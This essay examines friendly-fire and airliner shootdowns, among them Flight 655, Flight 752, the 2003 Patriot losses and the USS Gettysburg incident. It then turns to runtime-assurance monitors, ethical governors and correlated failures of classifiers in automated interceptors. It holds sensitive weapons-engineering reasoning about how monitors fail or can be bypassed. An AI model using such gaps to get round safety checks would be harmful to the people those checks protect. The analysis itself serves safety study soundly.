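On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai about seven minutes earlier. According to the US Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the plane was climbing inside its published airway and replying with a civil transponder code. The ship's Aegis system recorded the climb correctly.

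The crew came to believe that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving toward the ship. One sailor had reported a military transponder code, but the investigators thought the sailor's equipment had stayed pointed at the airfield after the airliner moved away and had probably picked up another aircraft there. The crew attached evidence from one aircraft to the track of another, which resembles the danger Farrell describes. Several sailors also reported that the aircraft was descending, although their displays showed it climbing. The investigators attributed this largely to stress and a tendency to fit the data to the expected attack.

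The airliner's place of take-off also contributed to its misidentification. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that long-range surveillance can sometimes track an enemy aircraft from take-off, and treats departure from an enemy airfield as strong evidence of identity. But both fighters and airliners used the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and the Vincennes's crew labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because it came from there. The flight had also left late, so it did not match the timetable that a sailor consulted. Most of the radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the rest did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

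A firing threshold would probably not have saved the flight. If *Cm* is the 37 deaths an Iraqi aircraft had caused on the frigate Stark the year before, and *Cw* is the 290 deaths on the flight, the threshold is 89%. A crew that believes it has an F-14's code and a diving aircraft could easily put *p* above that. A hard constraint against firing at a climbing aircraft in a civil airway with a civil code would have stopped the shot if the software took these facts from the radar and not from the sailors' reports, but it would also have protected an attacker who flew like an airliner.

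The captain had only a few minutes and was fighting a surface battle, which limited what could be done. But the ship's displays showed the correct altitude, and reading it would have taken seconds.

### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on alert for retaliation. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards crew near Tehran used two missiles to shoot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left the city's main airport, killing all 176 people on board.

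Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An aircraft leaving the airport therefore appeared to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to the command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required the operator not to fire without approval, but the operator fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft.

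This account comes from Iran's investigation of its own forces. A Canadian forensic team reviewing the case in 2021 found no evidence that the attack on the airliner was premeditated and thought the operator had likely mistaken the plane for a hostile target. The team blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open on a night when they expected an attack, and said Iran had not adequately explained what happened.

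If Iran's account is right, the rule that should have protected the flight was only an instruction to a person. If the launcher had needed a signal from the command centre to fire, the broken link would have prevented the launch, but it would also have left the battery unable to fire at a real cruise missile. A no-fire corridor over the airport might have failed, because the launcher's software would have placed it 107 degrees off.

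The base rate also matters. Iranian commanders had good reason to think an attack more likely than usual, but airliners kept leaving Tehran as normal. The authorities could have grounded them until the alert ended, which needed no new technology and would have protected everyone on board. Failing that, they could have given the battery the airport's departure times.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

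Much less is public about the third case. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 was about to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, when something struck it twice in quick succession, according to Kazakhstan's preliminary findings, reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). The pilot first suspected a bird strike, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). The damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

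Kazakhstan's later interim report said that warhead parts had presumably caused the damage but that investigators could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* names a Russian Pantsir-S, a short-range gun and missile system, and says that electronic warfare had disrupted the aircraft's communications. If so, the jamming that protected Grozny from Ukrainian drones may also have blocked signals that a Pantsir crew could have used to recognise the airliner. Kazakhstan's preliminary report advised airlines to assess the risk of flying where satellite navigation fails.

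President Vladimir Putin accepted in October 2025 that Russian air defences were responsible (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau*, 2025). He said that Ukrainian drones had been in the area and that the Russian system had suffered technical faults. In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement with compensation. The *Joint Statement* (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system".

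That phrase fits two different events. The crew may have mistaken the airliner for a drone and fired at it on purpose, or missiles meant for a drone may have exploded near the airliner. A better firing threshold could prevent the first, but the second calls for limits on where a missile may fly and explode. In a letter published by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval in July 2025, a Russian air-defence captain supposedly says that he authorised the strike on orders from the defence ministry and blames poor communications equipment, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025). The letter points to a deliberate shot, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it is genuine.

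The investigators are also examining how Russia and Azerbaijan assessed the flight's risk and how civil and military controllers coordinated, according to Hronika.kz's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash*. In spring 2026, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister was still promising a final report that would explain step by step when the aircraft was hit and what caused the crash.

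## Friendly aircraft shot down despite identification systems

A military aircraft flying home is much better protected than an airliner, which relies on unencrypted signals and may be watched by a foreign army's crew. The military aircraft carries encrypted IFF and follows a route published by its own side, and the batteries below have orders not to shoot it. Interceptors have still destroyed such aircraft, and the inquiry reports show which part of the protection failed.

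The best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and a friendly jet attacked a Patriot radar. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, Patriot's role in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a battery's radar. The batteries therefore had little reason to fire at any aircraft, but in both shootdowns their software reported a missile.

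### The Tornado over Kuwait

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at almost 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings, which give this sequence:

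1. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar began tracking the Tornado.
2. The software compared the track with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles available worldwide, and the descending jet met them.
3. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply.
4. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
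5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

An encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The battery's equipment for encrypted queries was working, so the board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission. The Tornado's crew did not follow the procedure for flying home without IFF because they did not know their IFF had failed.

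All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an older, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes. It counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power could not have answered in the older mode either.

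The missing IFF reply left the Tornado without a friend label and also helped its track meet the software's criteria for a missile, one of which was the lack of a reply. Missiles do not reply to IFF queries, so this criterion makes sense if the only other objects in the sky are friendly aircraft with working transponders.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. The narrower criteria the board suggested, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would have put less of a burden on the crew. Planners could also have sent the Tornado home by another route if they had considered where the Patriots were and in which directions they could fire.

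### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

In another incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The U.S. Army reported no deaths or injuries.

IFF could not protect the battery because it identifies aircraft to people on the ground but does not identify ground units to pilots. To spare the battery, the pilot would have had to know where the Patriots were or recognise the radar's signal as American. A fighter's equipment can detect that a radar is tracking it, but not whether the radar's operators intend to fire. The Defense Science Board's public summary covers this case in one sentence, which omits how the Patriot had categorised the F-16 and how long the pilot had to decide.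 The full report is classified. Even so, the case shows that tracking a friendly aircraft by mistake can cause harm before the battery fires.

### The F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at every target before a launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the arrangement. The batteries kept their software in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but put their launchers on standby so that no missile could launch.

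On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Electromagnetic interference gave the Patriot system a false track of a ballistic missile. To prepare for an engagement, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

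Hawley thinks the interceptor then switched on its own seeker, looked for the ballistic missile, and found White's jet instead. White died. In this account, the people who launched the interceptor never knew a friendly aircraft was involved. According to the Defense Science Board's slightly different summary, the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the software misidentified the jet, better criteria or a working IFF reply might have saved White. If the system fired at a false track, the F/A-18 could have answered every query correctly and still been hit, because its replies would have been assigned to another track.

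An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence after the launch to stop the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. To abort the missile, the director would first have had to realise that an order to get ready had launched it. The chance for a second look before firing depended entirely on the launchers not being ready, so the order to prepare them also removed the only thing stopping them from firing. A separate command to permit firing would have allowed the launchers to be prepared without also freeing them to fire.

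### Automation bias in Patriot crews

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports and stop looking for evidence against it. Hawley traces automation bias in Patriot to Safeguard, a 1970s American system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's automatic mode was based on Safeguard's engagement logic, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use automatic mode.

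In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for an operator to handle each step. The Army left the war confident in that mode, then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers. After the 2003 losses, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

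An Army briefing supports part of this account. The officers who controlled Patriot engagements had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Such training was poorly suited to Iraq, where Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been wrong. A crew trained for a heavy missile attack would not have expected such a large share of false alarms.

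Still, bias explains only part of the Tornado case. The Patriot crew had no wider air picture, no codes for the older IFF mode and no reply to their query, so they had almost nothing to check the software against. They also had not chosen the missile criteria or designed the display. *Machine Failing* (2024), an academic article, argues that flaws in software procurement and development contribute to military accidents, and uses the 2003 Patriot losses as one of its cases.

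Hawley also doubts that training alone can solve the problem, because people are very poor at watching a reliable machine and stepping in when it occasionally fails. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley does not oppose automation, however, because operators who distrust the system and insist on controlling each step could let missiles through in a mass attack.

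### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

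The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had launched drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the ships that night. Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more cruise missiles. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and their system had labelled the two jets "unknown".

Several safeguards could have corrected this:

- **IFF.** The ship's equipment had recurring faults. It displayed old replies, failed to show Mode 5 replies, and did not match IFF data to tracks from the fleet's shared sensors.
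- **Link 16.** The data link was down for about three hours that evening and had been working poorly for weeks.
- **Radar.** The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own set.
- **Planning.** Not every unit received the air-defence plan. The cruiser's captain was surprised to learn that jets from the strike mission had been reassigned to air defence.

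The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They had good reason to be suspicious of a silent track only if the equipment worked. If a working set gets a reply from 95 friendly jets in 100, for example, and missiles never reply, silence makes the odds that a track is friendly twenty times lower. If the set is broken, silence should leave the odds unchanged.

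Others in the strike group had better information. At about the time of the shots, its legal officer noticed that the display now showed friendly symbols for what it had previously shown as a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

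The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means colleagues speaking up to stop a mistake, but does not mention the faulty equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, so even a well-trained crew on another ship could have faced the same misleading screen.

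### Two cases from 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. CENTCOM said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time and that the cause was under investigation.

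The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the jets, rather than a ground battery, as "air defences" suggests. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) relays the Journal's account, in which Kuwaiti officials were on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members. The War Zone thought the damage to one jet fitted this account but could not confirm it. If this account is right, a pilot chose the targets, and the case provides little evidence about automated interceptors.

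An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The pilot survived. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes the finding as preliminary. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". Neither term specifies whether a transponder, a radar or a pilot was at fault.

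### Sorting the causes

Only three of these losses have enough published detail to compare.

| Cause | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or failed signal | Aircraft's transponder did not reply | Not established | Ship's IFF did not show replies properly |
| Wrong classification | Jet met broad missile criteria | Yes in one account, no in the other | Crew took jets for cruise missiles |
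| False track | No | Yes, in Hawley's account | Not reported as a cause |
| Broken data link | Battery had only a radio relay | Not established | Link 16 outages and poor performance |
| Over-trust in automation | Crew trained to trust the software | Automatic mode left on behind a single safeguard | Crew assumed that IFF and Link 16 worked |
| Training | Little practice with false alarms | Drills by rote, in Hawley's view | Ship and strike group seldom worked together |
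| Source | Ministry of Defence | Defense Science Board; Hawley | Air Force Times; The War Zone |

These causes include both badly designed rules and sound rules applied to wrong information. One way to tell them apart is to replay each case with only the rule or only the information corrected.

The Tornado would have survived under the existing rules if its transponder had worked. Even with a dead transponder, it would probably have survived if the criteria for classifying a target as a missile had been narrower.

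Nobody would have fired towards White's F/A-18 without the false track. If Hawley's account is right, a stricter rule against shooting friendly aircraft would not have helped, because the software had no basis for linking the target to a friendly aircraft. A rule requiring a separate order to fire would have given the tactical director another chance to stop.

The Gettysburg incident is closer to a pure failure of information, since a correct IFF display would probably have saved both jets. A rule against firing on any unidentified track near the carrier would have saved them too, but it would also have kept the crew from firing at a real cruise missile. Under a less risky rule, the crew would draw no conclusion from a missing reply while the IFF equipment is faulty, but this works only if someone reports the fault.

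The public record does not show a crew or computer in any of the three cases firing at a track that its own display labelled "friend". The label that would have triggered the rule against engaging friends was missing, so the rule was never broken, and making it impossible to override would not have saved any of these aircraft. Safe return corridors, which the Defense Science Board recommended, had a better chance of saving the Tornado because they depend on an aircraft's position, not on its reply to an identification signal. The Tornado was already following the published height and speed for its return.

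Learned classifiers could make the missing label a bigger problem. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic in Small Wars Journal, argues that an error in an AI model would repeat in every system that runs it, whereas the 2003 failure was confined to one battery. This overstates the difference, because the criteria that led Patriot to classify the Tornado as a missile were generic ones programmed into its computer, and other batteries with the same software could have made the same mistake. Ruzic's concern is stronger when applied to fixing the error, because a learned model is harder to correct than a written criterion.

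### Changes since 2003

The first change, a standby procedure adopted after the Tornado was shot down, failed within two weeks, when it was part of the sequence of events that led to White's death. Under the second, much stricter change, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Patriots did not shoot down another friendly aircraft in that campaign, but they did not fire at anything else either. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this kind of approval, so the rule effectively made Patriot unusable. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed to be intercepted.

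The RAF board's recommendations included more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The commander who reviewed them added an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Both measures address the fault in the Tornado. In May 2004 the ministry said it was carrying out the recommendations, but that does not show that they worked.

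The US Army said in 2004 that it had improved Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. Hawley agrees that some things had improved by 2017. The Army had accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script.

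The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF system used in 2003, had "performed very poorly", and that exercises had shown this before the war. The board asked for Mode 4 to be fixed and for a better shared picture of the sky. By 2024 the Navy had a newer encrypted mode, but Gettysburg's equipment did not always display the replies, a problem that stronger encryption does not solve.

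Since that loss, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software and started 15 training initiatives. Officials praised how quickly contractors fixed the faults. The Navy has not published test results showing whether a crew in the same position would now recognise the jets, and it redacted many of the investigation's conclusions.

### How often the safeguards succeed

Inquiries begin after a shootdown, so they rarely count the aircraft that a safeguard saved. The two Patriot shootdowns can look rare or common depending on the comparison. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board noted that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which makes the rate per opportunity smaller still. But Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, and two of those, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

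These figures don't measure how well the safeguards worked, because they don't include how many friendly aircraft the software initially mistook for missiles. The accident reports would look the same whether IFF or a crew had stopped 198 of 200 such mistakes (99%) or two of four (50%).

Near misses would help fill the gap, but they leave little trace unless someone records them, and a crew that holds fire for a good reason may never learn what the object was. The Register quotes a witness to a near miss in which an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Hawley also mentions unconfirmed reports of close calls in 1991.

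Simulation can supply the missing count, because testers know which tracks are friendly. In 2005 the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, wrote that judging Patriot at battalion level required simulators with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Testers can repeat a simulated raid a thousand times with a dead transponder or a missing data link. But the count covers only the faults they think to include, and a Patriot test designed before April 2003 might well have left out a false missile track with a friendly jet nearby.

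## Hard constraints around a learned classifier

Programmers wrote the criteria by which Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile, so the board of inquiry could say that they were too broad. Nobody can read a learned classifier's criteria in this way, because they consist of millions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers can still limit what the classifier can do by putting simpler software between it and the weapon, a method aviation engineers call runtime assurance.

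### A simple monitor over a complex component

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with the rescue of a student F-16 pilot in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the Arizona desert.

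An unverified component, here the pilot, controls the aircraft most of the time. If a monitor calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, a recovery manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance takes over. The monitor works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying, so engineers don't have to verify it again when they change the software that flies the aircraft.

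A monitor also has to act before anything breaks the rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time, so the monitor must keep the car within the smaller set of states from which it can still stop. If a missile flies at 800 metres per second and takes three seconds to abort, the monitor has to give the order while the missile is still at least 2.4 kilometres from a no-fire corridor.

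The method grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998) as a way to change control software safely while a system is running. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, Lui Sha, one of the developers, applied it to aerospace in 2001 and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity".

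The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving vehicles. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design. According to the paper, a monitor can be trusted only if it is isolated from the rest of the system and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. A no-fire rule on an interceptor can easily be isolated and still not be sufficient to ensure safety.

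Runtime assurance works best when a result is much easier to check than to produce. A simple program can check that a missile's path stays out of an airport's airspace, but checking that a blurred shape is not a light aircraft is about as hard as identifying the shape in the first place.

An interceptor also has no fallback that is safe for everyone. Level flight well above the ground is safe for the F-16 and for the people below, but an interceptor that holds fire leaves the power station exposed to a real attacker.

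### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards organisation ASTM in 2021, turns this idea into requirements. ASTM's committee wrote it for the flight safety of unmanned aircraft, not for the choice of targets. Designers surround the unverified part, called the "complex function", with a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch that selects which function controls the aircraft. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who come from the industry and the regulators behind the standard, these added parts need the same level of assurance as the function they restrain.

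The protection has a defined coverage. Let *M* be the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *R* the set in which some recovery function can keep the system safe. The system is covered only where the two overlap:

coverage = *M* ∩ *R*

Designers must ensure that nobody uses the system outside the conditions its hard constraints cover. For example, jamming puts an interceptor drone whose monitor relies on satellite navigation outside those conditions, even though its software keeps running without an error message.

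The standard also restricts the data a monitor may use. Data of unproven quality must first pass through an "input manager", which checks that each value is possible and consistent with other measurements. ASTM gives the example of a compass heading, which must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. A range check alone would not have caught the 107-degree error that Iran says its launcher had when the crew shot down Flight 752, because every bearing the launcher reported was a possible one. Comparing those bearings with a second source of direction might have caught the error.

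The problem is worse for a learned classifier's output. An input manager can confirm that a confidence score lies between 0 and 1 and does not change erratically from one image to the next. But a score can pass both checks and still be wrong, and there is usually no second instrument that measures whether somebody is on board. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function, which for an interceptor means not relying on a monitor to compensate for a weak classifier.

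### Shield AI's monitors

The American company Shield AI says it is building monitors to this standard for Hivemind, its software for flying combat drones without a pilot. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), by an engineering director at the company, describes a safety layer between Hivemind and the aircraft's flight controls. The layer's ground-collision monitor first flew in June 2025, on a Cessna 170, and gave "Pull Up" alerts when it detected simulated terrain. In August, Hivemind steered a small remote-control aircraft toward a simulated hazard, and the monitor intervened. In November, the team added a second monitor for keeping clear of other aircraft and flew four collision scenarios with it.

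That second monitor relied on ADS-B, so in these tests it could avoid only aircraft that broadcast their positions. Logan lists aircraft that do not cooperate as the next phase of work. The monitors guard against collisions but do not check the choice of target, so a drone that never flies into a hill or an airliner may still fire at the wrong aircraft.

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, gives Shield AI's monitors a larger role in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026). In his account, they could make the drones more predictable and so help commanders judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. "Compliance by design" means building legal duties into a weapon from the start of development instead of leaving them to the operator. Mako names three kinds of technical safeguard: discrimination logic, geofencing (boundaries on a map)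 and abort mechanisms.

This may be true of where the drone flies, but not necessarily of whom it attacks, because Shield AI does not describe the monitors as checking a target's identity. Geofencing and aborting are fairly easy to verify, but discrimination logic, which has to tell a fighter from an airliner, is not. Mako acknowledges that companies' secret algorithms are hard to validate under jamming and that operators may trust them too much.

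### The ethical governor and its successors

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed putting a separate check on an autonomous weapon well before the aviation standard existed. He set out the architecture in a 2007 report, where he concluded that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). Arkin, Ulam and Duncan then built and demonstrated a prototype, described in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009).

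The governor stands between the robot's planning software and its weapon. It holds a set of constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, each written in formal logic and in ordinary text. If a proposed attack violates one, the governor intervenes, notifies the planning software so that it can replan, and alerts the operator to the possible infraction. A person can then find out which rule stopped the weapon, information that a neural network's score would not provide.

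Nallur (2020), in the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, writes that constraints offer a kind of mathematical certainty, because the forbidden state never occurs if the software enforces the constraint correctly. But Nallur adds that distinction and proportionality are very difficult to turn into constraints, and that no known governor can work out whether an attack is proportionate. Designers also have to choose the rules in advance, so the machine is poorly prepared for situations they did not foresee.

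For interceptors, proportionality is less of an obstacle than distinction where a commander can settle it beforehand for a whole area, for instance by banning shots below a set height over a town. Distinction must be judged for every object in the sky, and Arkin's governor depends on the rest of the robot to supply the facts.

Recent proposals have improved how engineers write and enforce rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that state what to do in a given situation, followed by exceptions introduced by "unless". When several exceptions apply, the last one in the list wins. The paper gives nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals. If a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise, unless the patient has done too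 few repetitions, in which case it offers encouragement, unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it enforced the rules with negligible delay. The format would suit an interceptor. An officer could write "engage a hostile track, unless the shot crosses the air corridor, in which case hold fire". But if someone later added "unless the target is heading for a hospital, in which case engage", the corridor would lose its protection whenever a target was heading for a hospital, because the last exception overrides the earlier ones. The test also took place in much better conditions than an interceptor battery has at night, since a camera could follow the patients' movements and a smartwatch reported their pulse.

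In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a public registry that ties every AI agent to a legally responsible person. Software would check each act against machine-readable legal documents as it happens. For armed forces, they suggest turning the mission plan into such a document. The proposal is still a design, and they list empirical validation among the open questions. A registry could help establish who answers for an unlawful shot, but the software would still need information on whether the target was an airliner.

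### A rule about position and a rule about people

The same battery can have two constraints, "do not fire outside this area" and "do not fire on a crewed aircraft".

A boundary constraint depends on a measured position. Engineers can estimate the measurement error by tracking an aircraft whose position they already know. If the radar is almost never wrong by more than 100 metres, they can move the boundary 100 metres inward to allow for the error. They can also install a second instrument that works on a different principle.

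No sensor measures whether an aircraft has people in it, so the second rule depends on a label, which often comes from a learned classifier. Engineers can prove that the software obeys this statement:

- If the system labels an object "crewed", it does not fire.

What everybody wants is a different statement:

- If an object is crewed, the system does not fire.

A proof that the weapon never fires at an aircraft labelled as crewed does not show that it never fires at a crewed aircraft. The proof takes the classifier's labels as given, and some crewed aircraft get another label. If the classifier fails to recognise 1% of crewed aircraft, even a perfect monitor acting on its labels lets the weapon fire at any aircraft in that 1%.

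Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the same gap for drones and self-driving cars. They recommend translating what a neural network perceives into an explicit model of objects and positions, on which other software can check rules. Errors from sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into that model, so they warn against treating it as "unquestionable ground truth". A label should come with the evidence for it, the time for which it is valid and the conditions in which the classifier is reliable. The paper is a research agenda and does not test an interceptor or any other system.

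Designers can sometimes base a constraint on a measurement, such as altitude, instead of on the classifier's output. A ban on shots above 5,000 metres protects airliners at cruising height even if the classifier mistakes every one of them for a drone. It does not protect an airliner that has just taken off, and it also protects any attack drone that flies above the limit. Such a rule is useful where civilian aircraft and attack drones rarely fly at the same heights. It helps much less for light aircraft, which fly about as low and as fast as a Shahed drone.

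### When two checks fail together

A second check is the obvious answer to a classifier that makes mistakes. Suppose the first classifier misses 1% of crewed aircraft, and a second one, which can veto the shot, also misses 1%. If their errors are independent, both fail in 1% of 1% of cases:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

That is one crewed aircraft in 10,000. But the same conditions often fool two classifiers that work from the same thermal image. Suppose that, for this reason, the second classifier misses 20% of the aircraft that the first has missed. Both then fail in

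0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%

of cases. This is 20 aircraft in 10,000, twenty times as many.

Testing the two classifiers separately would not reveal the difference, because in both versions of the example each can miss 100 aircraft out of 10,000. The number that both miss is about one in the first version and 20 in the second. To see this, testers have to run both classifiers on the same aircraft and compare the misses. They need a great many aircraft, because only those the first classifier misses provide information about the overlap, and a test with 500 crewed aircraft would produce about five such misses.

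Two systems are most likely to fail together when they run identical software. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for running critical operations with learned agents under a rules engine, cites experience from nuclear power, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. This may not be enough for learned software, because two networks with different structures can learn the same mistake from the same pictures. A radar measures echo size and propeller rotation, so it is more likely than a second camera network to fail at different times from the first, but fog or a low flight path behind trees may hamper both radar and camera.

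### Telling drones from birds and aircraft

The 1% in the example is invented, and recent experiments suggest it is optimistic for many conditions. The experiments also show how much a result depends on the test's similarity to the training data.

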